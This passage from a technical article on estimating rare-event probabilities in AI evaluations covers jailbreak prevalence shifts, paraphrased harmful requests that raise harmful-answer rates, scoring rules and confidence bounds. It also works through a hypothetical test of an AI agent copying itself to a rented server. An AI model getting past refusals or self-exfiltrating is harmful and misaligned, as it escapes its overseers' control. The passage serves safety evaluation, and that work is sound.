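For dangerous behaviour, the average probability is usually the right measure because it determines the expected number of incidents. But it can be a very poor summary of a set of achievements. If a benchmark has 1,000 tasks, one with p = 1/2 and the others with p = 2⁻⁴⁰, the average probability is about one in 2,000, or 11 bits, although 999 of the tasks are worth 40 bits each.

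A single task with no successes makes the average number of bits infinite if the evaluator takes the measured rate literally, and replacing the zero with a small number makes the average depend on the number chosen. The median is safer, provided the baseline solves more than half the tasks at least once. No single figure describes the two tasks above well, so an evaluator should give both.

### When the prompts change

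Every forecast in this section assumes that future prompts or tasks come from the same distribution as the ones tested. Jones and colleagues didn't test how accurate their forecasts are when the distribution changes, and their simulated attackers never adjusted a prompt after seeing the model's answer.

Suppose one prompt in 100,000 contains a jailbreak that works half the time, and no other prompt ever works. The overall probability is then one in 200,000, or 17.6 bits. If the jailbreak spreads online until one prompt in 100 contains it, the figure falls to 7.6 bits, although the model hasn't changed.

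An evaluator who knows how far usage can change can bound the loss. If no prompt becomes more than c times as common as it was in the evaluation, the overall probability can rise by at most a factor of c, which removes at most log₂ c bits. In the example, c is 1,000 and the loss is about 10 bits. This bound doesn't cover kinds of prompt that were absent from the original distribution.

Even harmless-looking changes to the wording of a request can have a large effect. Angell and colleagues drew 100 answers from Llama-3.1-8B to each of 100 harmful requests, and 11% of the requests produced a harmful answer. When they used the most dangerous of 25 paraphrases of each request, 61% did. The paraphrases weren't designed as attacks, so an ordinary user who kept rephrasing a refused question could find the same weakness.

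Changes to the system also alter q. A new version of the model, different tools or a longer limit on answers can make an old forecast irrelevant, as can a change in how the evaluator scores answers. Jones and colleagues suggest continuing to measure q on real prompts after release and refitting the line with the new measurements. This would reveal gradual changes in how people use the model, but a new jailbreak could do harm before it appeared in the data.

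## Checking, scoring and reporting an estimate

An evaluator can check how reliable an estimation method is by running it on events whose probabilities are known, usually from brute-force sampling with many more samples. The evaluator repeats each estimate many times and compares every result with the known probability. The worst results deserve close attention because a real evaluation often produces only one estimate, and the evaluator would have no way to tell if it was a bad one.

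Examining the estimates alone can't replace this test. *Sandwiching the marginal likelihood using bidirectional Monte Carlo* (Grosse, Ghahramani and Adams, 2015) describes what goes wrong in a similar problem, calculating how probable a set of data is under a statistical model. A small bug can make the results extremely inaccurate with little sign of trouble. A method can also err consistently in one direction even though its estimates hardly vary. Comparing several methods is a weaker check than it seems, because very different algorithms have produced nearly the same value, with little apparent uncertainty, when the true value was far away.

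The known probabilities contain errors too. In the benchmark of rare tokens, brute force found only about four successes for the rarest events. Parulekar and Liu repeated their comparison using only events with at least 20 successes, which limits the relative error in the known probability to about 22%. Under the balanced loss, their splitting method had matched or beaten quadratic logit decomposition on every model, but with this filter it did worse on at least one. Noise may explain part of the change, but the filter also removes the rarest events, where splitting had its largest advantage.

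Ideally, each repetition covers the whole procedure, including any training. Yang and colleagues trained one proposal for each single-token event, froze it, and drew 500 batches of texts from it. The spread of those 500 estimates doesn't show how much retraining the proposal would change the answer.

### Scoring the errors

One common score for an estimate p̂ of p is the relative squared error, (p̂/p − 1)², but Yang and colleagues show that it can be badly misleading. An underestimate has an error of at most 1, even if it is zero, while an estimate 100 times too high has an error of 9,801. By this score, the largest improvement over plain sampling in their tests was for the event with probability near 10⁻¹⁰, whose estimates were mostly too low.

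Wu and Hilton use the Itakura–Saito loss instead:

p/p̂ − ln(p/p̂) − 1

The loss is zero when the estimate is exact. It depends only on the ratio of p to p̂, so at every level of rarity an estimate ten times too low has a loss of 6.7 and one ten times too high has a loss of 1.4.

It is also a proper scoring rule, which means that an evaluator who is unsure of p does best by reporting its expected value. If p is equally likely to be one in a million or one in a trillion, the best report under this loss is about one in two million, or 21 bits. Under squared error in bits, which is not a proper scoring rule, the best report would be 30 bits, or one in a billion. If the event is dangerous, this second report understates the expected number of incidents 500-fold.

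The Itakura–Saito loss is infinite when the estimate is zero, which happens often with rare events. Instead of correcting the estimates, as Wu and Hilton did, Parulekar and Liu change the loss itself. For a single event, their loss is

p^(α−2) × ∫ (t − p)(t + ε)^(−α) dt, integrated from t = p to t = p̂

The integral adds up a penalty at every probability t between the truth and the estimate, with more weight where t is small. The constant α controls this weighting. At α = 1.5, the loss penalises overestimates and underestimates by the same factor almost equally, and above 1.5 it penalises underestimates more. With α = 2 and ε = 0, it is the Itakura–Saito loss. A small positive ε keeps the loss finite at zero.

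The table shows the penalties for the same errors under each score, with ε set to zero.

| Estimate | Relative squared error | α = 1.5 | α = 2 (Itakura–Saito) | α = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 times too low | 1.0 | 59 | 992 | 499,000 |
| 10 times too low | 0.8 | 3.0 | 6.7 | 40.5 |
| 10 times too high | 81 | 3.0 | 1.4 | 0.4 |
| 1,000 times too high | 998,000 | 59 | 5.9 | 0.5 |

For audits of catastrophic risks, Parulekar and Liu suggest an α between 3 and 6. They also propose an optional extra weight for the rarest events, although the known probabilities of those events are the least reliable.

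The choice of ε matters for any method that often returns zero. With α = 2 and the ε that Parulekar and Liu used, a zero gives a loss of about 3,000 for a one-in-a-billion event and about 3 million for a one-in-a-million event. When they varied ε over four orders of magnitude, the main comparisons between the two activation methods hardly changed, but the importance samplers' losses fell steeply as ε grew. An evaluator should therefore report how often a method returned zero as well as its average loss.

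Yang and colleagues' own score, the quantile log error, is easier to interpret. It is the 95th percentile of |log₁₀(p̂/p)| over repeated estimates, so a score of 1 means that 95% of the estimates were within a factor of ten (3.3 bits) of the truth. An estimate of zero counts as an infinite error, so a method that returns zero more than 5% of the time gets an infinite score. Plain sampling therefore needs about 3/p runs to score 1, because with fewer runs the chance of seeing no successes is above 5%.

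This score doesn't reflect the size of the worst 5% of errors or distinguish overestimates from underestimates. Someone assessing a danger also needs to know how many estimates were too low and by how much.

### From one in 100,000 to one in a trillion

An estimator can pass every test at a probability of 10⁻⁵ and still fail at 10⁻¹². Suppose a baseline can reach a score of s by ordinary work with probability 10⁻ˢ, and by a trick with probability 10⁻⁸ whatever the score. An estimator that misses the trick has an error of 0.1% at a score of 5, which no test would detect. At a score of 12, it estimates 39.9 bits when the true figure is 26.6.

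Systematic errors in splitting also add up over the levels, so they are larger at 10⁻¹² than at 10⁻⁵. Grosse and colleagues similarly warn that results on small problems may not show how a method will do on hard ones.

Testing the method on increasingly rare events of the same kind helps show whether its error grows. The evaluator can then state how far the claim lies beyond the rarest test. For example, if the rarest test event has a probability of 10⁻⁵ and the claimed probability is 10⁻¹², nobody has checked the method over the 23 bits between them.

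The next table shows how far researchers have checked each method.

| Method | Access needed | Typical error in p | Rarest probability checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | Repeated runs | Zero if there are too few runs | About 10⁻⁹, with 4.3 billion prompts |
| Importance sampling | Likelihoods under the baseline and the proposal | Too low | About 10⁻⁹ |
| Splitting during a run | Restarts and an intermediate score or grouping | Too low | About 10⁻⁵ for text |
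| Milestones | Prepared starting states | Too low | About 3% |
| Quadratic logit decomposition | Internal activations | Too high | About 10⁻⁹ |
| Splitting in activation space | Internal activations | Mixed, with some severe underestimates | About 10⁻⁹ |
| Extreme value fit | Graded scores | Either direction | About 10⁻⁸, for averages over many cases |
| Gumbel-tail forecast | Elicitation probabilities for many prompts | Too high for the worst prompt | The worst of 90,000 prompts |
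| Beta-binomial forecast | Repeated attempts at many tasks | Either direction | About 10⁻⁴ |

The last column shows where somebody compared the method with a known probability, but the method may have been inaccurate there. Quadratic logit decomposition, for example, was typically off by about three bits in Wu and Hilton's tests. The language-model checks at 10⁻⁹ covered only models with at most 2.6 billion parameters and texts of at most 50 tokens.

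### An upper limit on the bits

Some estimates provide a limit that remains valid at any depth. Suppose p̂ is unbiased and never negative. If it were at least 20p more than 5% of the time, those results alone would push its average above p. Therefore

Pr(p̂ ≥ 20p) ≤ 1/20

This is a case of Markov's inequality. With 95% confidence, p is greater than p̂/20, and taking logarithms gives

bits beyond baseline ≤ estimated bits + log₂ 20 = estimated bits + 4.3

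For 99% confidence, the evaluator adds 6.6 bits instead. The limit holds for any number of samples and any distribution of estimates, however skewed. *Studies in Lower Bounding Probability of Evidence using the Markov Inequality* (Gogate, Bidyuk and Dechter, 2012) applies this limit to importance sampling in large probabilistic networks.

The limit can be far from the true value. In the two-sided normal example, importance sampling missed the more likely region and estimated 29.9 bits when the true figure was 21.7. The limit was 34.2 bits, which is correct but not very informative. If the estimated probability is zero, there is no limit.

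Independent repetitions can tighten the limit. The chance that all k estimates are at least a times too high is at most 1/aᵏ, so the evaluator can take the lowest estimate of p and add only 4.3/k bits. If four estimates come out at 18, 19, 19 and 21 bits, the lowest probability is the one at 21 bits, and the limit is 22.1 bits. Averaging the four probabilities gives 18.9 bits and a limit of 23.2. But averaging is sometimes better, because the lowest of many scattered estimates may be extremely low, and a single estimate of zero removes the limit. The evaluator has to choose between the two rules before seeing the results. Similarly, someone who tries m estimators and reports the highest probability must add another log₂ m bits.

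The estimate also has to be unbiased in practice. Importance sampling is unbiased if the proposal can produce every success and the evaluator uses fresh draws after fitting the proposal. For splitting, the proof of unbiasedness by Bréhier and colleagues covers processes that move in discrete steps, such as a language model writing one token at a time. *Unbiased simulation of rare events in continuous time* (2021) states that existing implementations of splitting are generally not unbiased for the continuous processes it studies. Milestones, activation-based estimates and tail fits don't meet the requirement, because each depends on an assumption that can shift its average away from p.

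### Why the other limit is expensive

There is no equally easy way to show that p is small, because an unbiased estimate can still be far too low in nearly every repetition, as it was for the agent with a popular and an obscure approach.

To rule this out, the evaluator must either assume that the estimator missed no important region of success or collect many plain samples. By the rule of three, supporting a claim of at least 20 bits takes about 3.1 million samples, all of them failures, and 30 bits takes 3.2 billion. Gogate and colleagues note that the usual two-sided guarantees for sampling, based on the Chebyshev and Hoeffding inequalities, also require a number of samples inversely proportional to p.

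An exact draw from the baseline's successes would let us put an upper limit on p. Running a suitable sampler backwards from the draw gives an unbiased estimate of 1/p, and Markov's inequality then gives the limit. Grosse and colleagues get the equivalent of such a draw in their problem by generating the data from the statistical model itself, so that they know the hidden values behind the data.

If plain sampling can produce an event, each success is an exact draw, so an evaluator can use this approach to test a sampler on moderately rare events. If the baseline has never produced the event, there is no such draw, and the new AI's achievement can't substitute for one because the AI may have succeeded in a different way than the baseline would.

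### A worked report

All the numbers in this example are invented. A new model writes a correct program that finishes a calculation in 41 seconds. The baseline is one eight-hour run of an older model with the same prompt and tools, and the evaluator chose running time as the score before seeing any results. There are three pieces of evidence:

- The older model fails to reach 41 seconds in 2,000 runs, so the achievement is worth at least 9.4 bits.
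- Eight repetitions of an unbiased splitting method, two of which return zero, give an average probability of 1.9 × 10⁻⁶. This is 19 bits, so the achievement is worth at most 23.3 bits.
- An extreme value fit to the older model's best running times gives anything from 15 to 40 bits.

The main result should be the interval from 9.4 to 23.3 bits, with 19 bits as the point estimate. Each limit has 95% confidence, so both hold together with at least 90% confidence. For 95% confidence that both hold together, the interval widens to 9.1 to 24.3 bits.

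The evaluator should leave the tail fit out of this interval. The fit's lower end of 15 bits is higher than 9.4, but it depends on assuming that one process produces both the good programs and the exceptional ones. Its upper end is well above the limit from splitting. The fit can go in an appendix with the threshold and the range of tail shapes. Averaging 15, 19 and 40 would give a number with no clear meaning.

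The two zeros must stay in the splitting average, because dropping them would lower the estimate to 18.6 bits and make the upper limit invalid. A standard error for the 19-bit estimate would be misleading on its own, because it can be small even when splitting has missed a more likely route.

Because the score is a running time, the same 2,000 runs can also test the splitting method on easier targets. If 20 of the runs finish within 60 seconds, the older model's chance of reaching that time is about 1%, or 6.6 bits, with a relative error of 22%. Splitting should give a similar figure for the same target. The report should mention that the estimate of 19 bits still lies more than 12 bits beyond this check.

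Someone who wants to repeat or challenge the result needs to know:

- the baseline, including the model version, prompt, sampling settings and tools;
- the score, and whether the evaluator chose it in advance;
- the budget for each attempt and the number of attempts on each side;
- the estimator, with its settings and the result of every repetition, including zeros;
- the checks, including the rarest known event and the worst errors.

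A report should state the planned number of runs alongside the budget. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues note that an evaluator who chooses the number of tests or the passing rule after seeing the results needs a separate calculation to justify the stated confidence.

### One interval, two decisions

To claim an achievement, the developer can say that the program lies at least 9.4 bits beyond the older model. Claiming 15 bits would require about 98,000 failures, and claiming 30 bits would contradict the upper limit.

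Now suppose the same runs and splitting estimate came from testing whether an AI agent can copy itself to a rented server. The interval then means that its chance of success per attempt is between about one in 10 million and one in 670. Whether this is acceptable depends on the threshold the developer has set:

- If the threshold is one in 100, the agent is below it, because even the highest plausible probability is lower.
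- If it is one in 100 million, the agent is above it, because even the lowest plausible probability is higher.
- If it is one in a million, the result is unresolved, because the threshold lies inside the interval.

Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues also let an evaluator return "unresolved" instead of a pass or a failure. An evaluator can't settle the third case from the point estimate of 19 bits, even though that estimate is slightly on the dangerous side of the threshold.

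The uncertainty matters even more when the agent makes many attempts. Over 1,000 independent attempts, the point estimate implies a 0.2% chance of at least one success, but the interval runs from 0.01% to 78%, so a developer who requires the risk to be below 1% can't approve those attempts on this evidence. More repetitions of splitting might tighten the lower end, but lowering the 78% without further assumptions would require more plain runs.
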